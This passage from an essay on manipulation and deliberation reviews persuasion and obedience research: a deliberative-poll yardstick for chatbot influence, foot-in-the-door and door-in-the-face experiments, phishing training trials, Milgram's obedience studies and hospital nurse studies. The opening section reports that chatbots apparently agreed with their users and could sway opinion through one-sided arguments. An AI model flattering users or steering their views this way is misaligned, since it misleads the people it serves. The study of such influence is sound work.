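Kroner Dale and colleagues propose using deliberative polls to judge whether a chatbot has a good influence on its users. They suggest that a conversation with the chatbot should change people's views in roughly the way a deliberative poll on the same topic would. Measuring only how much people change their minds would not work, because a chatbot that gives someone accurate information ought to be able to change their opinion.

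To test this, the researchers took data from four national polls with 2,460 participants. They then asked more than 4,000 Americans to talk with one of six leading AI models, either about a topic from the polls or, as a control, about travel. On average, the opinions of people who discussed a policy moved in the same direction as the poll participants' opinions had, while those of people who discussed travel did not. But the polls on American policy had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and made opinions less spread out, and the conversations with the models did neither. The researchers suspect this may be because the models tended to agree with whoever they were talking to.

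With this yardstick, researchers don't have to say which policy is right, but they must assume that opinions in the polls changed mainly because of good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion. Kroner Dale and colleagues state this assumption openly. They must also assume that a different random sample of citizens would have changed their minds in much the same way.

Both assumptions are plausible, but either could be wrong. The order of the arguments in a briefing might influence people, as the order of trolley cases influenced philosophers, and so might the most confident speaker in each group. Researchers could test the first assumption by giving half of the groups the same briefing in reverse order, or by adding a weak argument to one side of it. If either change made a large difference to the final ratings, the poll would be measuring something other than good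 reasons. Repeating the whole poll with new participants would test the second assumption.

The yardstick also measures only the views people end up with. Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that a chatbot could move its users in the same direction as a poll by giving them faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore want developers to use the yardstick alongside checks on accuracy and fairness, and they warn against training models to match the polls. They treat a mismatch as a warning sign but do not claim that a perfect match would be ideal.

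### Which conditions help

Extra time alone has the least support from these experiments, although people who recommend deliberation often recommend it. It probably helps when people use it to learn something new. The sister in the care home example, for instance, could use it to ask for the doctor's full assessment.

No experiment described here varied only the balance of information, so the case for balance rests mainly on the polls and on the fact that people cannot weigh a reason they have not heard.

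The evidence that disagreement helps is more direct, because arguing with others helped the children who judged the broken cups and the groups that solved the card puzzle. If the sister has an aunt who thinks the father should stay at home, the aunt has a motive to ask the doctor what else could be done. But the results for adults discussing moral dilemmas were less encouraging.

All of this can fail if one party controls what people hear. The brother could invite only the relatives who agree with him, hand out only the pages of the assessment that suit him, and still let everyone talk as long as they like. The organisers of a deliberative poll have similar power when they write the briefing and choose the experts, and so does a company whose chatbot is the only other participant in a conversation. Participants are safer if people on each side of the issue can check the briefing before the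 discussion starts, and if anyone in the room can ask for information the organisers left out.

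## Field experiments with small requests and deceptive messages

People who want to influence someone in daily life generally ask for a signature, a donation or a password rather than a moral judgment, and they usually want it before the person has had time to think. In field experiments, researchers make such requests in ordinary settings to people who do not know they are being studied, and count how many comply.

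### A small request before a large one

A requester using the foot-in-the-door technique asks for a small favour, then a bigger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested it in two experiments in Palo Alto, California, published in 1966. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of their paper for psychology teachers, gives the details.

The first experiment involved 156 housewives. A caller who said he was from a consumers' organization phoned three groups of them. Three days later, these women and a fourth group received a call with a much larger request, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

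| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| The caller asked for answers to a short survey and, if the woman agreed, put the questions to her | 52.8% |
| The caller asked the same, but only signed her up for a later survey | 33.3% |
| The caller described the group and the survey but asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

Only about two thirds of the women in the first two groups agreed to the survey, and none of those who refused it agreed to the later visit. Freedman and Fraser still counted the women who refused. Excluding them would raise the share of the first group who agreed to the visit to roughly 80%, but the comparison with the women who got no first call would be unfair, because people who agree to a phone survey are probably more obliging to begin with.

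In the second experiment, researchers went to people's homes. They asked some residents to display a three-inch sign about safe driving and others to display a sign about keeping California beautiful. They asked two more groups to sign a petition on one of these subjects. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which earlier request, if any, each resident had received, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign on the front lawn for at least a week. Fewer than 20% of residents with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign and 47% of those in the other three groups.

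The 47% is the more surprising figure, because the petition these residents were asked to sign, about keeping the state beautiful, contained no information about road safety, and the second request came from a stranger.

### The size of the effect

Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), found a correlation of only 0.17 between receiving a small request and granting a larger one, even under optimal conditions. A correlation of 0 would mean that the small request made no difference, and 1 would mean that everyone who received it granted the larger one and nobody else did.

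Suppose that half of the participants receive the first request and that a share *p* of all participants comply. A correlation *r* then corresponds to a difference of 2*r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) between the two groups' compliance rates. If half of all participants comply, the difference equals *r*, so a correlation of 0.17 means that 58.5% comply after a small request and 41.5% without one. If a fifth comply, the same correlation means a difference of about 14 points (27% against 13%).

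Applying the formula in reverse gives a correlation of about 0.32 for the first group of housewives and at least 0.56 for the residents asked to display the small safe-driving sign. The most famous result in this literature is therefore more than three times the typical size. These figures also compare people who received a push with people who did not, so they are not swings.

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance had fallen over the decade, perhaps partly because of the request itself. Few people today would let half a dozen men they don't know search their cupboards after a phone call, and a technique can't show much of an effect when almost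 everyone refuses.

### Why a first request might matter

The best-known explanation is self-perception. Someone who signs a petition concludes from having signed it that they are the kind of person who supports good causes, and later acts accordingly. Other explanations are consistency, a wish to act in line with past behaviour, and commitment, a feeling of being bound to a cause after agreeing to help it.

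Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, tested self-perception by paying some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. Those who were paid could attribute their signing to the money. They were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic and, two days later, to agree to help with a canned food drive. The 1984 meta-analysis had also found that the technique's success depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. However, Dolinski (2009) reported a result that posed a "serious challenge" to self-perception.

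In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger argued that several processes operate at once and that some of them, such as irritation at being asked again, reduce compliance. He argued that the technique works best when people carry out the first request, when someone tells them how helpful they are, and when the second request continues the first. The housewives who answered the questions complied more often than those who only signed up, which is consistent with the first condition.

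If the self-perception explanation is right, the technique works partly through something like reasoning. A resident may think, "I care about this sort of thing, so I should take the sign." The inference is reasonable, but the requester arranged the evidence for it. The brother in the care home example could do the same by asking his sister to collect a few brochures, then pointing out that she evidently takes the idea of a home seriously.

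### Asking for too much first

In the door-in-the-face technique, a requester first asks for something so large that almost everyone refuses, then asks for what they really want. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tested it in 1975 by asking 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Students agreed much more often if they had just refused to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years.

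Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Germany and reported the results in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* Their assistants approached 410 people at the University of Cologne with the same requests, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, Genschow's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The compliance rates were close to those of 1975.

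Cialdini attributed the effect to reciprocity. The requester seems to make a concession by asking for less, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. To test this, Genschow and colleagues also included people who first heard a different request of about the same size as the zoo trip. These people had been asked twice but had not seen the requester back down, and they agreed less often than people who had refused the extreme request. This supports reciprocity, but it does not rule out the simpler explanation that two hours sounds short after a request for two years.

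Returning a concession is a moral norm, and a fairly good one. But the requester never wanted the two years, so they gave up nothing by dropping that request. A student who agrees in order to return the concession weighs the duty properly but is wrong about the facts, like the person who breaks a promise because of an accident that a con man invented.

The door-in-the-face technique has a small average effect, as does the foot-in-the-door technique. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) and *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) both separate verbal compliance, where people say yes, from behavioural compliance, where they do what they agreed to. The table converts the correlations on the assumption that half the participants comply.

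| Review | What people did | Correlation | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* | Either | 0.15 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* | Said yes | 0.126 | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* | Followed through | 0.052 (not significant) | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* | Said yes | 0.14 | 57% | 43% |
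| *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* | Followed through | 0.08 | 54% | 46% |

Some people may say yes to escape an awkward conversation and then reconsider at home. That would be weak evidence that second thoughts protect people, but the two kinds of result come from partly different sets of experiments, with different requests, so the gap between them may have other causes.

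In the 1984 meta-analysis, door-in-the-face worked only when the second request followed quickly, while foot-in-the-door worked equally well after a long gap. Neither result is a test of deliberation, because the delay came before the second request, when people did not know there would be one and so had nothing to think over.

### Writing against one's own view

A requester can also ask people to argue for something they oppose. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel discomfort when their actions and attitudes conflict, and they often relieve it by changing the attitude. In the induced-compliance procedure, researchers get participants to write an essay against their own view. Participants who felt free to refuse should change their attitude more than those who were told to write, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

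This prediction became a textbook finding based on small experiments. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) based its test on a 1983 study that had reported a very large effect with 30 participants in three groups of ten. The replication recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, experimenters asked two groups of students to list arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. They reminded one group that they could refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the committee to consider.

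Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their attitudes. On a nine-point scale, where higher numbers meant more support for the policy, the average afterwards was 2.60 for students who had a choice and 2.66 for those who had none. Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14. Writing the arguments shifted opinion by about half a point, whether or not students felt free to decline, and left most of them firmly opposed.

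Critics objected that the students in the second group still felt moderately free, perhaps free enough to experience dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply that participants in the equivalent group reported feeling even freer in nine earlier studies, whose researchers still counted the results as support for the theory. They agree that their study does not refute dissonance theory as a whole. But none of the more than 100 earlier experiments they list had registered its predictions in advance, and most had fewer than 25 people per group.

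Students who wrote against their own view did feel more conflicted and uncomfortable than the others. But those who felt worst ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. A simpler possibility is that the students partly persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, as people in the choice blindness experiments seemed to when they explained a switched answer. This need not be a failure of reasoning, since a student who had never considered what higher fees might pay for could have come up with a good point. But the committee asked for arguments on one side only, and a manipulator could do the same.

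### Whether agreeing to the sign was a mistake

The large sign was no better for residents who had earlier displayed a small one. Yet 76% of those who had received the small request agreed to the large sign, compared with under 20% of those who had not. This implies that more than half of the residents would have answered differently depending on a request made two weeks earlier. The estimate is rough because each group had only about 22 people, but the earlier request looks like a plain case of an irrelevant influence.

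It is less clear that anyone's moral deliberation failed. Accepting an ugly sign to promote road safety is generous, but refusing one is not seriously wrong. If the small request made residents think about road deaths for the first time, those who agreed to the sign may have had better reasons than those who refused. The reverse may be true if the request only made them anxious to seem consistent. Freedman and Fraser recorded what people agreed to but not why, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

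Most residents probably also decided within a minute, while a stranger waited at the door, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would have decided after deliberating. Researchers could test this by having half of the residents list the reasons for and against, then answer the next day.

### Small wrongs that grow

Step-by-step influence matters more when the last step is something people would normally condemn, as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where the shocks increased one switch at a time. In a milder example, Gino and Bazerman, in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), asked participants to catch others who cheated. Participants were less likely to object when the cheating grew gradually than when it appeared all at once.

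Whether an action is dishonest doesn't depend on how gradually someone worked up to it, so the participants' moral judgment changed for an irrelevant reason. They also had a clear duty to look for wrongdoing, unlike a resident answering the door to a stranger. But a watchdog may see that each report is slightly worse than the last and talk herself into accepting it, or she may never notice the change. Weighing reasons carefully would help in the first case. In the second, she would need to compare today's report with the original standard, which people seldom think to do when nothing seems to have changed.

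People's dishonesty can grow in the same way without anyone pushing them. In *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), Garrett and colleagues had participants advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of coins. When participants gained by misleading the partner, their lies grew larger with repetition. Brain scans showed a declining response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, which the researchers interpreted as people getting used to lying. If guilt normally prompts people to stop and think, a manipulator who starts small may keep it from growing strong enough to do so.

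### Deceptive messages at work

Phishing creates the conflict Millière describes between being helpful and following security rules in everyday work. Organisations respond with training, which should make people better at noticing the conflict.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month study at a large American healthcare organisation. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They examined the annual security course and randomly assigned employees to receive either no embedded training or one of several kinds, shown immediately after they fell for a simulated message. They concluded that both the annual course and the embedded training offered limited value.

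Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports that employees who had completed the annual course within the past 30 days did no better than those who were more than a year overdue. Embedded training had a tiny effect, with a failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower among trained staff than untrained staff, according to heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. An attacker may need to fool only one employee, and if 1,000 received a message, training would reduce the number fooled by about 17.

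The choice of message affected failure rates far more than training did. Expert Insights reports failure rates of 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about the organisation's vacation policy. The difference of 29 percentage points is about 17 times the average effect of training, and it illustrates the gap between average-case and adversarial robustness. An organisation that tested its staff only with the password message would wrongly conclude that almost none of them could be fooled.

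Repeated attempts increase the damage. According to SC Media UK's *Research*, 56% of employees clicked on at least one malicious link during the trial, more than a quarter failed at least twice, and one person fell for every message. An attacker needs only one click, so he still succeeds against an employee who ignores nine messages and clicks on the tenth.

The results do not refute Millière outright. Few employees paid much attention to the training, so the trial mostly measures the effect of offering it rather than the effect of absorbing it. Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing* notes that people who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later tests. However, very few completed it, and conscientious employees may be both more likely to finish a course and more careful with email. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because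 employees decided whether to finish.

A smaller randomised trial had somewhat more encouraging results. Rozema and Davis (2025) found that interactive training increased reporting of suspicious messages by 37% compared with no training among about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology company. Reporting helps a security team warn everyone else, even if some people have already clicked. We can't infer much from either trial about the officials whom Millière calls remarkably resilient, since their employers select them carefully and can punish a mistake severely. But most people get ordinary workplace training, and its results provide little support for his view that training makes people hard to manipulate.

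It is also doubtful that most of these employees deliberated and reached the wrong answer. A notice about vacation policy looks like routine business and gives the reader no reason to think that duties conflict. On Millière's account, people are vulnerable in this situation because they never notice anything to weigh. That may be right, but it limits how much protection he can claim deliberation provides. An attacker who can make a dangerous request look ordinary does not have to defeat anyone's deliberation, and employees who deliberated over every email would have little time to work.

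A low click rate is also not enough to show good judgment. An employee who deleted every message would never fall for a fake one, but would also miss a real change to the vacation policy and ignore colleagues who needed help. To measure both parts of robustness, rejecting fake messages and responding to real ones, a trial would have to mix genuine requests with the simulated attacks and count how many genuine requests trained staff wrongly ignored or reported.

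## Studies of obedience to authority

Unlike many employees who fall for a phishing message, the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments could hardly miss that something was at stake. An experimenter told them to keep giving a man electric shocks while the man pounded on the wall or, in most versions, shouted to be let out. They faced a normative conflict between keeping their agreement to help with research and not hurting someone. The experiments therefore test what people do once they have noticed such a conflict.

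### The procedure

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from in and around New Haven for what he described as a study of memory at Yale University. They included postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. He paid each man $4.50 and said he could keep it whatever happened. A session went as follows:

1. The participant and a likeable 47-year-old accountant, who was secretly working for Milgram, drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips said "Teacher", and the accountant always took the part of the learner.
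2. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.
3. The participant sat down at a fake shock generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The labels began with "Slight Shock" and reached "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches said only "XXX". A hidden battery gave the participant one real shock of 45 volts as a sample.
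4. The participant read out pairs of words and tested the learner's memory of them. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and press the switch, moving up one switch each time.
5. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer.
6. If the participant balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". If he still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

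In Milgram's experiment, none of the 40 men stopped giving shocks before 300 volts. Five refused to go on after that shock, four after the next one, and five more between 330 and 375 volts. The other 26, or 65%, continued to 450 volts. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to reflect carefully on the procedure and predict the result, and on average they expected 1.2% of people to go that far.

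Nine of the 14 men who stopped did so at one of the two shocks that made the learner pound on the wall. The pounding was a good reason to stop, and they responded to it. The learner then went silent, which was more alarming because he might have been unconscious or dead, but nobody stopped after 375 volts.

In later versions, the learner also spoke. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes the version Milgram filmed. The learner mentioned a mild heart condition before the session, complained about his heart at 150 volts, screamed from 300 volts and went silent after 345 volts. Again, 65% of participants continued to the end.

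### How much the situation mattered

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, each with 20 or 40 participants. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% did so, well below the famous 65%. The table gives the results for some of these versions.

| What was different | Reached 450 volts |
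|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Two other teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| The participants were women | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Nothing (the learner protested aloud from the next room) | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| The study took place in a dingy office, and the learner mentioned heart trouble | 19 of 40 (48%) |
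| The learner had agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The participant held the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting directions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
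| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (3%) |

Haslam and colleagues found eight features that reliably affected obedience. Obedience fell when the experimenter was absent, contradicted another experimenter, gave no direction to increase the shocks, or handed over to someone without scientific standing. It also fell when other teachers refused and when the learner was closer or was the teacher's friend or relative. It rose when someone else pressed the switches. A wish to hurt the learner cannot explain the results, since almost nobody chose the maximum voltage when free to set it.

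In the two versions with other teachers, 72.5% of participants obeyed when the others pushed them to, and 10% obeyed when the others refused. This swing of 62.5 points is larger than any in the trolley and disease problems. Most of it came from the refusals, which cut obedience by about 53 points compared with the version without other teachers, while encouragement raised it by only 10. The estimate is rough because Milgram ran the versions one after another and did not randomly assign people among them. It also measures what people did, and some who obeyed may have thought they were doing wrong.

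Some of this variation is consistent with good judgment. When two scientists disagree about whether to continue, a participant has a good reason to doubt that he must. The effect of distance is harder to defend, because a shock hurts the learner just as much when he is in the next room, although a participant who can see him has better evidence of his pain. Other facts that should have mattered had no reliable effect in the pooled analysis. In one version, the learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted, which made it especially clear that he had withdrawn his consent. Obedience was still 23 percentage points lower in that version than in the standard one, so the learner's 
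stipulation may have had an effect that a single group of 40 was too small to establish.

In a partial replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts to spare them the worst of the stress. According to The Artful Parent, 70% of his participants were willing to go further, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in the version of Milgram's experiment that he copied. This suggests that obedience had not fallen much in over 40 years, though it doesn't show how many of Burger's participants would have continued to 450 volts, as 26 of Milgram's 33 did.

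Burger also let some participants watch another teacher refuse first. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that they obeyed as often as the rest, and women obeyed about as often as men. Burger, quoted in Econlib (2017), pointed out that one person gives only limited information about what people normally do. However, these participants had also seen that refusing did not get anyone into trouble. In Milgram's version two people refused, the second only at 210 volts, which was further than Burger allowed anyone to go. A single early objector may not be enough to help others refuse.

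Petrova (2026) reports in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* that people were just as likely to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man.

### Handing over responsibility

In his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram proposed that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel responsible for what they do. If he was correct, deliberation would give people little protection against authority, because they would have stopped asking what was right.

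The participants behaved as if they still cared. Milgram saw them sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the first 40 laughed nervously, and three had uncontrollable fits of laughter, one so violent that he halted the session. The agentic state theory must also explain why 37 of 40 people continued in one version and only 4 of 40 in another, when the experimenter had the same authority in both. One could say that watching others refuse brings people out of the agentic state, but without an independent sign of that state, this only redescribes the result.

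Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Dolinski tested the idea by changing the participant's role. They report in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that people who teach the learner may obey less than people who only test him. This would fit Milgram's theory if teaching makes people feel responsible for the learner. They may also obey less because they have come to like him.

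The fourth prod, "You have no other choice", is the only direct order in the script. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins cites Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam's observation that no participant continued after hearing it. If people obeyed orders automatically, this prod should have worked best. But the experimenter used it only on people who had already resisted three milder prods, who were the most likely to refuse anyway.

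### Commitment to the research

Reicher and Haslam prefer an explanation they call engaged followership, in which participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the research was worth doing. To test it, they and Joanne Smith asked psychologists and students to rate how strongly a participant would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment. Participants tended to obey more in the versions where the raters expected them to identify more with the experimenter. This evidence is indirect, because the raters were not there and made their ratings decades later, and some may have known the results.

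If the engaged followership explanation is correct, participants could have deliberated and still continued giving shocks. A participant might have weighed the learner's pain against the value of science and given science too much weight, which would be a moral mistake in his reasoning rather than a failure to reason.

Some support comes from a questionnaire that Milgram mailed to participants weeks or months later. Many wrote that they were happy and felt privileged to have taken part in important research. But as The Psychologist points out, they had already received an explanation of the study, which could have influenced how they remembered their reasons.

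*Normalizing trust* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2017) used recordings of 91 conversations held immediately after the sessions. Some participants expressed support for the research, but most had apparently not continued out of commitment to science. According to PsyPost, those who had obeyed most often justified it by saying that the learner was not really being harmed. Hollander and Turowetz suggest in Hachette Learning's magazine that participants dealt with a confusing situation by treating it as normal. One man calmly told them to continue while another demanded that they stop, and they acted as if the second man could not really be in danger.

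Haslam and Reicher (2018) reply in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that these interviews confirm and extend their theory. The two accounts are compatible if people trusted the experimenter to keep the learner safe because they identified with him. But if every kind of trust counts as identification, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

Newer work also suggests that identification is only part of the explanation. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar linked refusal to harm someone with several factors, including how responsible participants felt and how much they valued respect for authority.

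### Doubts about the shocks

In 1968 Martin Orne and Charles Holland proposed the simpler explanation that participants did not believe they were seriously hurting anyone. One man who obeyed explained that the researchers would not have risked the trouble a serious injury would bring them, which was a reasonable and correct inference.

Milgram replied that 80.1% of participants later said they fully or probably believed the shocks were real. This figure combines people who were certain with people who had doubts. Gina Perry and three colleagues separated the two groups in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, using an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. They found that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. According to Spiked's *The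 Nazis were not ‘just following orders’* (2020), Perry's team also examined 656 questionnaires and found that believers were two and a half times more likely to refuse. Perry concludes that obedience rested on "commonsense judgements" about whether the scenario was convincing.

This pattern would make the results much less troubling, because people who thought they were hurting someone tended to stop. But obeying may have caused the reported doubts. Someone who has given every shock has a strong motive to remember having had doubts, and Milgram asked about belief only after participants had received some explanation. The interviews that Hollander and Turowetz used took place earlier but have the same weakness. People in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given, and Milgram's participants had far more reason to justify themselves.

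There is also evidence that many participants believed the shocks were real. In the first experiment, participants rated the pain of the last few shocks at 13.42 on average on a 14-point scale. Russell describes one man who later checked the newspaper obituaries to see whether he had helped to kill the learner. In most versions, Milgram had misled participants in the debriefing by telling them that the generator's labels were meant for small animals, which left them thinking the shocks were real but not dangerous. In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue that disbelief cannot easily explain how people behaved in Milgram's experiments and the many replications, or how they described the experience.

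Many participants were probably unsure whether the man was really in agony, but that doubt was not a good excuse for continuing. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that the man's agony is real takes a serious risk by giving him another shock. Participants could also have stopped and kept the money.

### Which instructions people followed

All three explanations assume that obedient participants carried out the experimenter's instructions. A 2026 study by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy in *Political Psychology* casts doubt on this. They obtained recordings from four versions of the experiment close to the standard one and analysed 136 sessions, after excluding those that were incomplete or irregular. Robbins describes the findings, as does Petrova (2026) in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*.

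Each shock was part of a five-step sequence in which the participant had to read out a question, say whether the answer was right, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. He had practised the sequence, the printed instructions lay on the desk, and the experimenter had told him it was very important to follow them exactly. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a participant skipped a step or defeated its purpose, for example by reading a question while the learner was screaming and could not hear it.

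| Measure | Obedient participants | Disobedient participants, before they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Shock sequences with at least one violation | 48.4% | 30.6% |
| Protest sequences in which they talked over the learner | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| People who never broke the procedure | none | seven |

Violations of the procedure were rare early in the session, when the learner was quiet. They became much more common as he protested and stayed common after he went silent. More than 60% of the obedient participants were still breaking the procedure in every remaining sequence. The experimenter had a script for participants who refused to give a shock, but rarely corrected those who ruined the memory test.

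Obedient participants went through more of the late sequences, in which violations were common, and this could account for part of the gap between 48.4% and 30.6%. But it cannot explain the difference in talking over the learner, because obedient participants did this more often than the others in every sequence in which he protested.

"Obedient" therefore describes only how these people treated the instruction to press the switch. Talking over the learner made another shock almost certain, because he could not answer a question he had not heard. This behavior fits poorly with engaged followership, since someone who cared about research on memory would want the learner to hear the question. It also fits poorly with the agentic state, since someone who was simply carrying out the experimenter's wishes would have followed the other steps too. The results don't rule out either theory, because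 a frightened person can believe in a task and still do it badly. They are also consistent with doubts about the shocks, since a participant who decided that the screams were an act would have had little reason to take the memory test seriously.

Kaposi and Sumeghy think that the scientific justification collapsed during the sessions. They interpret the experimenter's silence as having allowed this and as a form of coercion, because participants still had to give shocks even though the rules no longer applied. They acknowledge that recordings of what participants said and did cannot show why they broke the rules, which could have been because of stress, forgetfulness or a deliberate attempt to cope.

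Someone who talks over a protest is also less likely to take it in. Milgram had participants announce each voltage to remind them how strong the shocks were becoming, and those who obeyed skipped this step significantly more often than those who stopped. They may have been avoiding reminders of what they were doing, or just hurrying to finish the session.

### Arguing and continuing

Other studies of the recordings show that participants noticed the conflict. According to an earlier report in The Psychologist, Matthew Hollander transcribed 117 sessions and identified six ways participants resisted. Some were indirect, such as hesitating, swearing and laughing. The others were speaking to the learner, questioning the experimenter and trying to stop. Dolan (2016) notes in *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light* that both obedient and defiant participants resisted.

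In one transcript reproduced by Medical Xpress (2021), the learner has gone silent and the participant asks the experimenter, "Think he's alright?" The experimenter tells him to continue. After another silence from the next room, the participant announces 420 volts. He had asked the right question, but he gave the next shock without getting an answer. Kaposi argues in *‘Please continue’* that this mild phrase worked because it ignored people's worries without seeming hostile, and adds that participants quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude.

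Participants who stopped also seem to have been responding to reasons. In a 2008 meta-analysis of eight versions of Milgram's experiment, Dominic Packer found that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. The learner's later cries of greater pain did not have the same effect. Participants may have asked themselves whether he had a right to leave, and those who decided to ignore his first request may have found later ones easier to ignore.

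It is less clear how far the participants deliberated. Those who asked about the learner's health were looking for reasons, but we cannot tell from a recording whether they then weighed them. Some may have concluded that they should stop but lacked the nerve to say so, in which case the pressure would have changed their behaviour but not their moral judgment. Others hardly argued. *Obedience without orders* describes a participant who gave every shock without the experimenter ever having to order him to continue.

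Participants also had little opportunity to deliberate. They always had another question to ask, and the experimenter, the only other person in the room, wanted them to continue. Because each shock was only 15 volts stronger than the last, anyone who stopped also had to ask himself why the previous shock had been acceptable. This difficulty resembles the way agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

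These results count against the idea that people are safe once they notice that two norms conflict. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* even treats feeling a conflict as part of obedience, along with resolving it in favour of the authority. Millière could reply that the participants did not deliberate adequately, which is plausible given their situation. Researchers could test this by giving half of the participants ten minutes alone to think when they reach the 150-volt shock.

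### Nurses who receive an improper order

Two hospital studies tested obedience among people doing their normal jobs. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man phone 22 nurses, each alone on a ward. The caller, whom the nurses had not met, said he was a doctor and told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign the order when he arrived. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such orders by phone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list.

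Twenty-one of the 22 nurses prepared the drug and were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them. The capsules contained only sugar. When the researchers described the same situation to other nurses and to students, 10 of 12 nurses and all 21 students said they would not give the drug. They were about as wrong as the Yale students who had predicted the results of Milgram's first experiment.

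About half of the nurses who complied later said they had noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had read the label without taking it in, or had assumed that a doctor must know what was safe. That assumption is often sensible, because doctors know more about drugs and a delay may harm the patient, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who can sound like a doctor on the phone.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson found nearly the opposite in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). This time the order was for an excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Sixteen of the 18 nurses did not follow the order.

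Obedience fell from 95% in the first study to 11% in the second, but several things changed at once. The second study took place about a decade later, when nurses may have been more willing to question doctors and hospitals more worried about lawsuits. The caller in the second study claimed to be a doctor on the staff, which should, if anything, have made the nurses more likely to obey. Both samples were also small.

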